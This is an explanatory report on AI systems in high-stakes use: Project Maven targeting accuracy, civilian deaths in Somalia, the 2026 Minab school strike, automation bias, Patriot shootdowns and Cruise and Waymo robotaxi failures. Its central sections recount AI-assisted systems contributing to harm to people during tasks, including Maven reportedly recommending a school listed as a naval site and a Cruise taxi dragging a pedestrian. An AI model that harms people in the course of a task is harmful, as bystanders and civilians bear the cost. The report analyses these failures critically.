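The most widely quoted figures come from a 2024 Bloomberg article. Maven's models identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts working with the 18th Airborne Corps. Air Force Times reports that the models' rate fell below 30% in bad weather or poor visibility. The human rate is useful as a baseline because, according to Manson, the Maven team had long struggled to judge its models without one. But summaries of the article don't define a correct identification.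 The 60% could be recall, meaning the models missed 40% of objects, or precision, meaning 40% of their detections were false.

A model that is worse than an analyst on each image can still find more objects overall by scanning more images. If the figures measure recall, and analysts have time for a fifth of the images, they would find about 17% of the objects, while a model that scans every image would find 60%. Modern War Institute (2026) similarly says that algorithms can exceed people in scale but not necessarily in accuracy. In bad weather, though, the model would miss more than two thirds of the objects, so finding nothing in an area would be poor evidence that the area was clear.

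These figures describe models that are at least two years old, and the Pentagon does not seem to have published a newer overall percentage. More recent evidence is mixed. In 2023 the military began a large effort to collect pictures of Chinese vessels, and it later showed the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff a model that could recognise a Chinese destroyer. But Manson said in 2026 that accuracy was still "not where anyone would want it to be". Some drone boats have only one camera, and a drop of ocean spray on the lens can interrupt tracking.

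Attempts to put automatic target recognition on the drones themselves had not succeeded either, she told Bateman, partly because it was difficult to install the models on many different drones and they never arrived on time. In Ukraine, the director of a company that makes semi-autonomous drones told Military Times that automatic targeting captures fewer than half of targets because they are camouflaged. The company's system is separate from Maven but faces the same problem.

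### Speed and analysts' time

The military's evidence of benefit is mostly about speed and staffing. The Missile Defense Advocacy Alliance reports that passing on targeting data took 12 hours in a 2020 exercise and now takes less than a minute. *Building the Tech Coalition*, a study from Georgetown University's CSET, found that the 18th Airborne Corps matched the best artillery firing efficiency in recent history with nearly 2,000 fewer soldiers than the targeting cell for the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets* reports that 20 soldiers handled the same workload in a demonstration.

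Kraus reports that in Ukraine the corps passed along 70 possible targets on some days and 267 on its busiest day. The US has also used Maven in its 2026 campaign against Iran.

None of these figures gives the share of targets that were correct. If the 20 soldiers split the 1,000 targets an hour in the Army Times headline evenly, with one soldier checking each target, they would have 72 seconds per target. One officer described rapidly agreeing with the algorithm: "Accept. Accept. Accept." The saving is real if the soldiers have time to reject wrong detections, but otherwise some of the speed comes from not checking them.

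Maven's supporters also say that it protects civilians, and at least one case supports them. Just before a drone strike, an analyst took 40 seconds to notice a shepherd walking into view. When the team later ran Maven on the same video, it found the shepherd faster. One member of the Maven team told Manson that "the machine can't be worse than a human", but the 2024 figures contradict this. Others told Manson that the military can limit errors fairly well. Manson said in an interview with NPR (2026) that doing so requires continual testing.

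### Civilian deaths in Somalia

Airwars, a British group that records civilian harm from airstrikes, used its records from Somalia to try to examine the claim about civilians. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) compares the two years on either side of December 2017, when Maven reached Baledogle airbase. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) gives the counts used to calculate the deaths per strike in the table.

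| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Minimum deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with reported civilian deaths or injuries | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |

Shabibi concludes that there is no evidence Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. That is a fair reading of the numbers, but they are not enough to show that Maven increased harm.

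Most of the increase in deaths came with the increase in strikes. At the earlier rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, so the additional strikes account for about 35 of the 54 additional deaths. The other 19 reflect more deaths per strike. The share of strikes that harmed civilians rose from one in seven (about 9 of 64) to one in five (about 31 of 153), but this change may be due to chance. If the underlying risk had not changed, a gap this large would still appear roughly one time in four.

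Maven might have contributed to the rise in strikes, since one of its aims was to find more targets faster. But shortly before it arrived, President Trump declared part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". Until then, the military had needed near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. The administration loosened those rules and let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes.

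Policy seems to have mattered more than software over the longer record. Common Dreams reports 48 US strikes in Somalia during Obama's eight years, 63 in 2019 alone under Trump, and 51 in all four years under Biden. Maven spread through the armed forces during Biden's presidency, yet strikes in Somalia became much rarer. The operators also disconnected the software at first, so it can hardly have influenced the earliest strikes in the "after" period.

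The counts are uncertain. Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* gives a minimum of 91 civilian deaths since 2007 from declared or likely US actions. The four years in the new analysis add up to 104, so it probably includes strikes for which American responsibility is less clear. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism gathered much of the pre-2019 information, and the change of record-keeper partway through the "after" period could also affect the comparison. The official count is no more reliable. The Intercept (2020) reported that US Africa Command had admitted only two civilian casualties in more than a decade, although its own documents listed allegations of at least 18 in the first half of 2019.

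Manson reports that during the 2019 raid in Syria on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, Maven detected a vehicle that the human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. A man named Barakat says he was on his way home from work at an olive press when the strike blew off his right arm and killed his two friends. The US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review. If Barakat is right, Maven correctly detected a vehicle, but a vehicle detector gives no information about who is inside.

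A better test for Somalia would compare strikes that used Maven with strikes that did not, from the same months and under the same rules. The Pentagon could do this with its own records, but information about which strikes used Maven is classified.

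## The strike on a school in Minab, Iran

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, missiles destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, a city in southern Iran, killing more than 150 people, most of them children. The US military was using the Maven Smart System to plan its strikes. *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (Woodcock and Dorsey, 2026) notes that much of the public debate was about whether an AI system had mistaken the school for a military target.

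Satellite images showed the building's walls, separate entrance and playground, and an American analyst had noticed the change years earlier. The military's target database still listed the school as a naval facility. Maven's detectors have trouble with snow and camouflage, but nothing like that seems to have hidden this building.

The Pentagon had not published its inquiry by late October. Satellite images, videos and lists of the dead show fairly well what happened on the ground. Accounts of what happened inside the US military come mainly from officials who spoke to reporters anonymously and disagree on some points.

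### How the school stayed in the database

The school stands on land that used to belong to a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a powerful branch of Iran's armed forces. Satellite images from 2013 show a single compound. Later images, according to the Washington Post's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026), show walls between the school and the base from 2015, separate school entrances by early 2016 and, on Google Earth, a play area as early as 2017. Some pupils were children of Guard officers who worked next door, and others came from local families.

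The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) maintains a database of thousands of potential enemy locations. Each location has an agency responsible for keeping its record up to date. A person familiar with the process told the Post that in this case it was probably either the DIA or the intelligence staff of Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East. The volume of data could have overwhelmed the staff, the same person said. The military built the database in the 1980s, and people still update much of it by hand. Its automated replacement is years behind schedule, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises a Los Angeles Times investigation.

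In 2019 an analyst saw that the site had changed and noted this in a digital intelligence tool. The tool had no link to the target database, so the note never reached the commanders. Staff reviewed the building several more times, but nobody corrected the record. An unnamed US official gave a similar account in the Associated Press' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026), saying that one analyst had identified the building as a school as early as seven years before the strike, but the people who develop targets did not know.

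A target list becomes unreliable over time even if few sites change use each year. Suppose, for illustration, that one military site in 200 passes into civilian use each year. After ten years without updates, about 5% of the records would be wrong (1 − (199/200)¹⁰), so a list of 1,000 targets would contain about 49 civilian sites. The Los Angeles Times found that some of the target data the US used in Syria in the mid-2010s was 10 or 20 years old.

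### The warnings and the approval

To guard against this, the military's platform for developing targets has alerts that prompt users to re-verify old intelligence. In July, CNN reported that senior commanders had bypassed such warnings and approved strikes, including the one that hit the school. Two of its unnamed sources said the commanders did so for "expediency", in a rush to provide targets for the start of the war. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), which retells the CNN report, adds that analysts could not update all the information before the strikes began.

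Alerts based on age are easy to dismiss because most old records are still correct. At the invented rate above, 95% of the alerts on ten-year-old records would concern sites that were still military. Commanders who ignored every alert would therefore usually be right, but they would also strike every school on the list. Hospitals have a similar problem with alert fatigue, but a nurse who gets a false sepsis alarm can usually rule it out at the bedside, while re-verifying a target takes new images and an analyst's time.

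A person must also approve every target, whether software or a person proposed it. A former senior defence official told the Post that staff nominate a target, legal advisers review it and a commander, usually a three-star officer, approves it. It is unclear who approved this target. An optional step called target vetting checks whether the underlying intelligence is accurate. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that it would be unthinkable to skip vetting for strikes on the first day of a campaign. Central Command reviewed its targets before the war, but no public evidence shows whether that review included vetting.

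According to the Semafor article *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026), reviewers would also have looked at the target again in the last 24 to 48 hours before the strike. If they had noticed anything odd, they would normally have asked for a computer comparison of old and new satellite images. But a reviewer who saw only recent images would have had no reason to think the walls were new.

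Several approvals are much weaker than they look if they all depend on the same record. Suppose a lawyer, an intelligence reviewer and a commander each catch four out of five wrong targets. If they use independent information, all three will miss an error only 0.8% of the time (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2). If all three rely on one database entry and it is wrong, they may miss the error every time. For example, a legal adviser can correctly conclude that a naval base is a lawful target without knowing that the building recorded as a naval base is a school.

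### The strike and the number of dead

Teachers heard that bombs had begun falling on Tehran at around 9:40 a.m. They decided to send the children home and phoned the parents. At 10:15 Iran's state media announced that all schools would close. The provincial governor put the strike at around 10:45, but a teacher who survived said about 11:16, and a father told the Post that he reached the school at around 11:20 and was waiting outside when the strike began. The later time seems more likely. Several parents who had come to collect their children died with them.

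Airwars (2026) counts at least two missiles that hit the school and the pharmacy next to it, and the legal journal Just Security describes three strikes. Eight munitions experts who reviewed a video for the Post said it appeared to show an American Tomahawk cruise missile hitting a building near the school. Neither Israel nor Iran has Tomahawks, although President Trump suggested that Iran might have fired one.

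Counts of the dead range from 156 to 182. In a letter published in July by the Office of Senator Schiff (2026), senators used one of the higher figures and said that, if true, this would be the US military's largest civilian casualty incident since 1991. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) gives the figure from a UN mission that also investigated the strike.

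| Source of the count | Dead | Children among them |
|---|---|---|
| Iranian state media, in CNN's reports | 182 | 168 |
| Iranian state media, in the Washington Post | at least 175 | "many" |
| US senators, July | at least 175 | about 120 |
| Airwars | 157 to 168 | at least 123 |
| UN mission | 157 | not given |
| Prosecutor of Minab County, April | 156 | 120 pupils |

The figure of 168 children is probably a misunderstanding of the state media's total for all the dead. Other outlets reported 168 as that total, and the prosecutor treated it as the earlier total when revising it to 156. The prosecutor's count consists of 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a pharmacy technician and a six-month-old fetus. Airwars found independent sources for 152 of those 156 people. Its own count of 157 is based on names, so it is the best-documented minimum.

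### What Maven and Claude did

The American version of Maven uses Claude, a large language model made by Anthropic. People familiar with the system told the Post that Maven suggested targets, ranked them by importance and gave precise coordinates while the military was planning for Iran. The Decoder reports that Claude, inside Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. According to EconoTimes, Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the school site.

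Other accounts give Claude a much smaller part. Albergotti describes it as a tool that quickly scans and summarises relevant documents, and writes that language models cannot yet make targeting decisions. heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* concludes that Claude apparently played no decisive role in selecting targets. A former senior defence official told the Post that the US had been developing targets in Iran for decades and that it would be surprising if this site had not already been on a list.

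These accounts are partly compatible, because "suggesting a target" can mean at least two things. Software might find a new target in fresh intelligence, or it might move an existing database entry up the list for the first day. The second is more plausible for a building that had not moved in decades. In that case, Maven could have recommended the school without having "identified" it, and the recommendation would have been wrong even if Maven had ranked the database entries accurately. CNN's March article *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence* fits this reading. Its sources, whom military investigators had briefed on their preliminary findings, said that Central Command created the coordinates using outdated information from the DIA.

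Claude might then have summarised the old record, or it might have had nothing to do with this target. Neither the Pentagon nor Anthropic has released any output about the school that could show which is true.

The military was already in a dispute with Anthropic when the war began. The company forbids the use of Claude in fully autonomous weapons and for domestic mass surveillance. The Trump administration called these objections a "supply chain risk" and was replacing Claude with rival models. As far as anyone has reported, the strike on the school was not autonomous. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said in March that humans would always make the final decisions on what to shoot. David Petraeus, a retired general, believes that a human made the final decision about the school.

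### The dispute over the cause

Albergotti's sources, who are former military officials and people familiar with parts of the campaign, blame the people who gathered the intelligence and maintained the lists. They argue that AI would probably not have made this error, because it can take in much more information than a human analyst. They also say that even an internet search could have found the school. Reuters reported that a scan of Iranian business listings did find it.

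This is a good argument that AI could have prevented the strike, but a weaker one that AI had nothing to do with it. The military already had an advanced AI system in use and either did not use it to look for signs of civilian use or did not act on the result. If Maven did recommend the site, the software passed the analysts' old mistake on to the commanders. Albergotti also wrote this in March, months before CNN reported the bypassed warnings.

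Bloomberg's September account of the inquiry puts more weight on the software. *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026) reports that officials familiar with the findings described outdated intelligence, an incorrect classification of the site, compressed timelines and heavy reliance on AI-enabled systems. These officials were closer to the inquiry than most of Albergotti's sources. But "heavy reliance" may mean that staff believed a wrong recommendation, or only that the software let them prepare more targets than they could check. The first problem would call for better user training, and the second for more reviewers or fewer targets.

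A third explanation is that the Pentagon had dismissed the people whose job was to prevent strikes like this one. Congress directed the creation of a Civilian Protection Center of Excellence in late 2022. Its staff's work included updating the no-strike lists of protected sites such as schools and hospitals. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the office, and that work stopped, according to Wes Bryant, who led its assessments of civilian harm. Bryant also lost his government job in the spring 2025 cuts, ProPublica reports.

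Bryant is knowledgeable but not neutral, and some of Bryant's evidence complicates the argument. The no-strike list was already out of date, and well known to be, while the office was still working on it. The cuts may well explain why nobody found the error in the sixth year after the 2019 note, but not why nobody transferred the note to the target database during the previous five.

The last explanation is the speed of the campaign. Three people familiar with vetting told the Post that older targets may not have received updated checks because of the speed and scale of the operation. The US had hit 5,500 targets by 11 March. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* gives a White House total of more than 13,000 in the first 38 days. The military probably could not have prepared so many strikes so quickly without Maven, so speed and AI are hard to separate as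 causes.

Old data seems to be the only element common to every account. Officials disagree about why so many checks missed it. In March, people briefed on the inquiry told The New York Times (2026) that nobody had yet established who had failed to verify the data. A US official later told CNN that the failures went back years and involved many layers of possible mistakes. Quite possibly, correcting any one of several of these mistakes would have saved the children, in which case there is no single true cause.

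### How long a reviewer has

If 1,000 targets are reviewed one at a time around the clock, each gets about 86 seconds in a 24-hour day. With 20 reviewers working in parallel, each target gets about 29 minutes, or about 14 minutes if each reviewer works only 12 hours. The number 20 is an assumption, since the military has not published how many people reviewed these targets.

A reviewer can read a summary and check that the coordinates match in 86 seconds. Half an hour might be enough to compare two satellite images and search for the building's name. If a thorough check took two hours per target, the reviews would take 2,000 hours of work and require 84 reviewers on duty at all times that day. The average over the campaign's first 38 days was much lower, at about 340 targets a day, which would give the same 20 reviewers about 84 minutes per target.

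The 86-second calculation is fair to the commanders only if the targets were reviewed on the day of the attack, and much of that review should have happened earlier. The school was a fixed site, and the Israeli military has said that the two countries spent "thousands of hours" identifying targets and building their lists before the war. But planners added hundreds of locations to the American list in the weeks before the attack, and it is not clear whether the school was one of them. A lack of time on 28 February is a poor excuse if the school had been on the list for years, but the 86-second figure may be more accurate if it was added late.

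### Automation bias

Psychologists divide the mistakes that automation bias causes into errors of commission, in which someone acts on a machine's wrong advice, and errors of omission, in which someone overlooks a problem because the machine gave no warning. Accepting a school as a recommended target would be an error of commission, while assuming that a target was fine because the software had flagged nothing would be an error of omission.

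*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2024) tested this on 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants decided whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile, then could change their answer after receiving advice that supposedly came from a human analyst or an AI system. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust the algorithm. Those with a little knowledge were the most likely to rely on it too much, and the effect levelled off among those with the most knowledge. A short introductory course could therefore make an operator's judgement worse. However, the participants were members of the public, and no lives depended on their answers.

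*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) made the stakes feel more serious by using a simulated drone mission. Participants briefly saw pictures of enemies and civilians, then decided whether to fire on one of them. A robot then agreed or disagreed at random. When it disagreed, people reversed their decision in most cases, and their accuracy fell from about 70% to about 50%. A fairly accurate human reviewer can therefore do no better than chance after seeing bad advice before settling on an answer.

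Training does not remove the problem. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), Qazi, Ali and colleagues tested 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of AI training, including how to evaluate its output critically. The doctors diagnosed six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT. The researchers inserted errors into the advice on three of the cases for half of the doctors. Those doctors scored about 73% on average, compared with about 85% for those who got correct advice. The trial was small. It also had no group without AI advice, so it shows the harm done by wrong advice but not whether the tool helps on balance.

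People can also reject sound advice, as distrustful participants did in the *Adjust for Trust* experiments. If CNN's sources are right, this was at least part of what happened before the Minab strike, when commanders overrode the software's warning that the intelligence was old. That looks more like a decision to accept outputs that helped the schedule and ignore those that would have delayed it than like excessive trust in the software. The experiments can't test this motive well, since their participants weren't working to a military schedule.

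### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The US military had already learned that an approval given under time pressure may be worth little. Patriot is an air-defence system that tracks objects with radar, classifies them and recommends whether to fire. During the invasion of Iraq, Patriot units shot down two allied aircraft.

On 23 March 2003, a Patriot system misclassified a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The aircraft did not answer the electronic signal used to identify friendly aircraft. The Patriot crew had about one minute to decide. They fired and killed both airmen. On 2 April, Patriot units shot down an American F/A-18 that had been misclassified as a ballistic missile, killing its pilot, Nathan White.

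A British board of inquiry found that several faults contributed to the first shootdown. The criteria for classifying an object as an anti-radiation missile were too broad. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the US, so the crew lacked the wider picture of the airspace. The army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. The board concluded that if the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

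The American review came from the Defense Science Board, a group of outside advisers to the Pentagon. It pointed out that friendly flights far outnumbered enemy missiles. Patriot units dealt with nine ballistic missile attacks, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, more than 4,000 for each attack. Even if the system very rarely mistook an aircraft for a missile, it could therefore produce about as many false targets as real ones. The board found that the system worked largely automatically and recommended giving operators more involvement and control.

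A Patriot crew had a reason to hurry, because a real missile would have killed them if they had waited too long. The school could not attack anyone, and delaying that one strike by a day to get a new satellite image would probably have done very little harm. The Patriot cases also show that, to be useful, an approver needs information from outside the system being checked and a real opportunity to say no. The commanders in 2026 could have had both, while the crew that shot down the Tornado had hardly any of either.

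### The inquiry and the changes to targeting

The military knew fairly soon that it had probably hit the school. CNN's *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* (2026) reports that analysts completed the first two stages of the usual damage assessment within a week, and that these indicated that the US was responsible. In the third stage, the DIA would normally examine all the relevant images and intelligence, but nobody had ordered this by early July.

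CNN's sources disagree about why. One said that the DIA review and the separate inquiry could have happened at the same time. A US official replied that the inquiry replaced the review because the case needed investigators independent of Central Command and the agencies involved in the strike. That concern is reasonable, since the DIA maintained the database that was wrong. But Central Command also restricted the interviews to a handful of officers, and commanders still striking Iran might have learned from them how to avoid another mistake.

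The investigators gave Central Command their findings in April. In June, Trump said of the strike, "I don't think it was us." According to Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026), Bloomberg reported in October that Hegseth's advisers had told staff the report would be published after the 3 November elections at the earliest. By comparison, the Pentagon took less than a month to accept responsibility and explain what had happened after an American missile killed ten civilians in Kabul in August 2021.

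In March, over 120 Democratic members of Congress asked Hegseth about the use of AI in the strikes. In their July letter, the senators demanded the full, unredacted investigation and a plan to prevent a repetition. The Republican senator Mike Rounds also said that Congress had not received enough information. Admiral Cooper has testified that the incident "correlated" with a US attack, which is less than a formal admission. The UN mission cited grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. An honest mistake about the target does not automatically rule this out, because the law of war requires commanders to take feasible precautions to verify what they attack. The bypassed warnings and the 2019 note are therefore relevant legally as well as technically.

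Central Command has responded to the strike by using more AI. The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike* (2026), drawing on Bloomberg, reports that the command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir made dozens of changes to the system. Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is military or civilian. The military has added more publicly available information and stricter procedures for refreshing planned targets before anyone authorises a strike.

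This could help a great deal, because software can check every record and leave the difficult ones to people. If 50 sites on the invented list of 1,000 old targets are now civilian, software that flags 90% of them and wrongly flags 10% of the military sites would produce 140 flags, 45 of them correct. Twenty reviewers working around the clock could then spend almost three and a half hours on each flagged site, instead of 29 minutes on every site. But five civilian sites would remain unflagged, and a reviewer who trusts the software may look at those less carefully than before.

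Maven still can't correct the military's authoritative databases. If it detects a school at a site recorded as a naval base, a person has to change the record, as someone should have done in 2019.

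## Driverless taxis on city streets

Nobody checks a driverless taxi's decisions before the car acts on them. The passenger can't steer or brake, and the company's remote staff mostly give advice when the car requests it. A software fault can therefore endanger other people on the road within seconds.

Two American companies have run driverless taxis on a large scale. Cruise, which belonged mostly to General Motors (GM), began its San Francisco service in the summer of 2022 and lost its permit in October 2023. Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company Alphabet, now operates in 15 US cities.

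### A safety manoeuvre that dragged a pedestrian

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her into the path of a Cruise taxi in the next lane. According to Smart Cities Dive, the taxi struck her at 18.6 mph. It stopped, then drove on with her underneath, dragging her 20 feet before coming to rest with a rear wheel on her legs. She survived with severe injuries.

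Cruise hired Exponent, an engineering firm, to find the technical cause. IoT M2M Council's *Accident report slams Cruise leadership* summarises the findings. Before the first collision, the software had correctly detected and tracked the woman and the other car. After the Cruise car hit her, the software classified the collision as a side impact, so the car pulled over towards the outermost lane instead of making an emergency stop. Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* lists three errors behind this: the software misjudged where the woman was, which part of the car had hit her, and where the car itself was.

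Exponent attributed the taxi's impact with the pedestrian to the driver who had thrown her into its path, but *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) finds that the taxi had several possible ways to avoid hitting her. The software was not designed to recognise that a car in the next lane was about to hit a pedestrian, and it lost track of her after that collision. When the taxi began to pull over, the software had no record of having run someone over. Her legs were partly visible in one camera's view, but the software did not detect them.

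Engineers use the term "minimal risk condition" for the safest state a car can reach when it can't continue its trip. Pulling over is usually a good way to reach it. For example, a taxi that stays in its lane after scraping a parked van may cause another crash or block an ambulance, and moving to the kerb avoids both. Cruise also had another reason to keep lanes clear, since people in San Francisco had complained about its stranded cars almost from the start.

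But pulling over is safe only if nobody is under the car or right beside it. The software had not detected a person there, so the car moved as if the space were empty. The errors that made the software wrongly choose to pull over also left it without the information that would have shown the danger. A flat tyre is much easier to handle because the car can still detect what is around it as it pulls over.

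Testing on typical collisions would not easily reveal this problem. Suppose that one collision in 500 leaves a person under the car. Pulling over would then work in the other 499, and most test programmes would rate it highly. But driving with someone under the car may crush them, while stopping needlessly blocks a lane for a few minutes. It is therefore reasonable to keep the car still after any impact that might have involved a person, even if most of those stops are unnecessary.

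*Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* points out that the robotaxi would not have dragged the pedestrian if it had waited for remote confirmation before moving. That seems realistic, because Cruise's remote contractors apparently knew about the dragging almost immediately, according to *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024). The company's own crisis team worked it out on its own early the next morning.

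### What Cruise told the regulators

Cruise at first told some regulators only that the car had stopped after hitting the woman, Fortune (2024) reports. On 3 October, the company showed officials a video of the crash, but transmission problems kept some of them from seeing the car pull forward and drag her. According to ITS International's *Cruise says it 'fell woefully short' in aftermath of October 2023 collision*, Cruise's staff did not mention the dragging aloud in these meetings.

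Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that Cruise hired to review its conduct, blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude toward regulators, but did not find that the evidence established an intent to mislead. In November 2024, however, Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report about the crash, and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine. Smith (2024) notes that GM, Cruise's parent company, was also a client of the law firm, and that the firm's report omits GM's internal discussions.

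California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October 2023. Cruise acknowledged that the department had cited the company's failure to disclose the dragging as one reason. In November, the company recalled the software in 950 cars so that they would stay still after a crash like this one. Its chief executive resigned, and Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024) reports that the company dismissed nine executives and laid off 24% of its employees. GM stopped funding the taxi business in December 2024, citing growing competition and the cost of expansion.

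The fault badly injured one person, and Cruise had a software fix within about five weeks. Much of the later damage to the company came from its response. That response was also a safety problem, because the rest of the fleet could repeat the manoeuvre and regulators who did not know about the dragging had no reason to demand a change. The suspension came 22 days after the crash.

It is harder to say whether the response destroyed the business. The DMV might have suspended the permits for the dragging alone, and GM also had commercial reasons to leave. Waymo has kept its permits through several recalls, which suggests regulators tolerate faults they hear about promptly. But none of the faults behind those recalls had injured anyone this badly.

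### Waymo's recalls in 2025 and 2026

When a company recalls its driverless taxis, it files a report with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of vehicle safety, and changes the software or restricts where the cars may drive. The cars rarely have to go to a garage. Waymo has filed at least five recall reports in a year.

| Recall | Vehicles | What the cars did | Remedy at the time of filing |
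|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 3,067 | Drove on past stopped school buses | Software update |
| May 2026 | 3,791 | Slowed but did not always stop for floodwater on faster roads | No driving where and when flooding was likely |
| June 2026 | 3,871 | Entered construction zones on freeways | Pause in freeway driving, then software update |
| November 2026 | 4,488 | Entered closed freeway lanes | No freeway driving |
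| November 2026 | 4,488 | Failed to stay stopped for police hand signals | Software update |

American drivers must stay stopped while a school bus has its red lights flashing or its stop arm extended. Waymo's cars have a feature that keeps them from blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. In August 2025 the company changed how its software predicts what other road users will do. According to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), some cars then stopped for a bus, calculated that they might be blocking it, and drove on. The feature had not caused this problem before the update. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations but no collisions, and it had installed a correction in every affected car by 17 November.

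Waymo's cars continued to pass school buses illegally after the software correction. Austin's school district counted 19 illegal passes. The Robot Report says that five of them came after Waymo had assured the district that it had fixed the software, and that in one case a student was still in the road. In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the fix was adequate. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents happened after Waymo said it had completed the update. According to *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (St-Pierre, 2026), Waymo replied that it had received no school-bus citation since March.

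At least one of the later incidents also involved a human error. The National Transportation Safety Board's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account of it. On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin stopped for a bus that was picking up children. The car sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms.

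The car had been right to stop, and the human check made things worse. A safer design would keep the car still as long as its own sensors detected flashing red lights, whatever the human assistant answered. Five human drivers also passed the same bus illegally. Eleven days later, a Waymo car struck and injured a child near a school in Santa Monica, and NHTSA opened a separate investigation.

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes five driverless taxis driving past ramp-closure signs into freeway construction zones in Phoenix on 19 April. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that marked a closed lane. In some cases the software failed to recognise the construction zone, and in others it gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards. All the cars had corrected software by 29 June.

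Rivers (2026) reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that Waymo's cars were involved in eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November. Another car drove onto the shoulder while trying to overtake police who were deliberately slowing traffic. California's DMV banned Waymo from the state's freeways from 11 November, calling its operations there an "imminent hazard to public safety". Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that the company then stopped freeway rides in all its markets.

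### When every car has the same fault

Seven Waymo cars could make the same kind of error on the same day, such as misreading a closed lane, because they ran the same software. A human driver who makes that error usually has little effect on drivers across town. Failures that share a cause are called correlated failures, and an average failure rate does not reveal them.

If each car in a fleet of 1,000 taxis has a 0.1% chance of getting stuck on any given day, an average of one car gets stuck per day. If the failures are independent, ten or more cars will get stuck on the same day only about once in nine million days. If the failures all have the same cause, no cars get stuck on 999 days out of 1,000, and the whole fleet gets stuck on the remaining day. The average is the same in both cases, but a city that can easily tow one car a day can't quickly tow 1,000.

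Shared software produces this result only when the same condition reaches many cars at the same time. A power cut can do this because it affects every junction in a district at once. Cars meet school buses at different times and places, so the fault in the 2025 update appeared as scattered incidents over several weeks.

A large power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025 knocked out the traffic lights. eWeek's *Waymo Pulls Nearly 4,000 Robotaxis From Freeways After Recall* reports that Waymo had to take its cars off the road because they could not operate without proper traffic signals. Waymo, however, said its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes ask a remote worker for confirmation. The power cut caused so many requests that some cars waited a long time for an answer and added to the congestion.

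If 600 cars each send a question at the same moment, and 30 people can each answer one a minute, the last car waits 20 minutes, possibly in the middle of a junction. If the same 600 questions came in evenly over 24 hours, one would arrive every 2.4 minutes, and a single person on duty could answer them all. A company that plans its staffing around an average day will have far too few people for a power cut.

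Stopping to ask is sensible for one car, just as pulling over is after most minor collisions. When hundreds of cars do it together, they can block the streets that fire engines and ambulances need, and more people than usual may well need emergency services during a power cut. A better fallback would not depend on a quick reply. For example, the company could direct cars away from the affected area as soon as the first few report dark traffic signals.

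Waymo installs new software in stages, which should limit correlated failures because a fault can show up in a few cars before the rest get the update. This did not catch the school-bus fault. The update was in broad use by mid-September 2025, and the first known incident came on 22 September. Shared software also lets one good correction improve the entire fleet in about two weeks, faster than anyone could retrain a city's human drivers.

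### How often Waymo's cars crash

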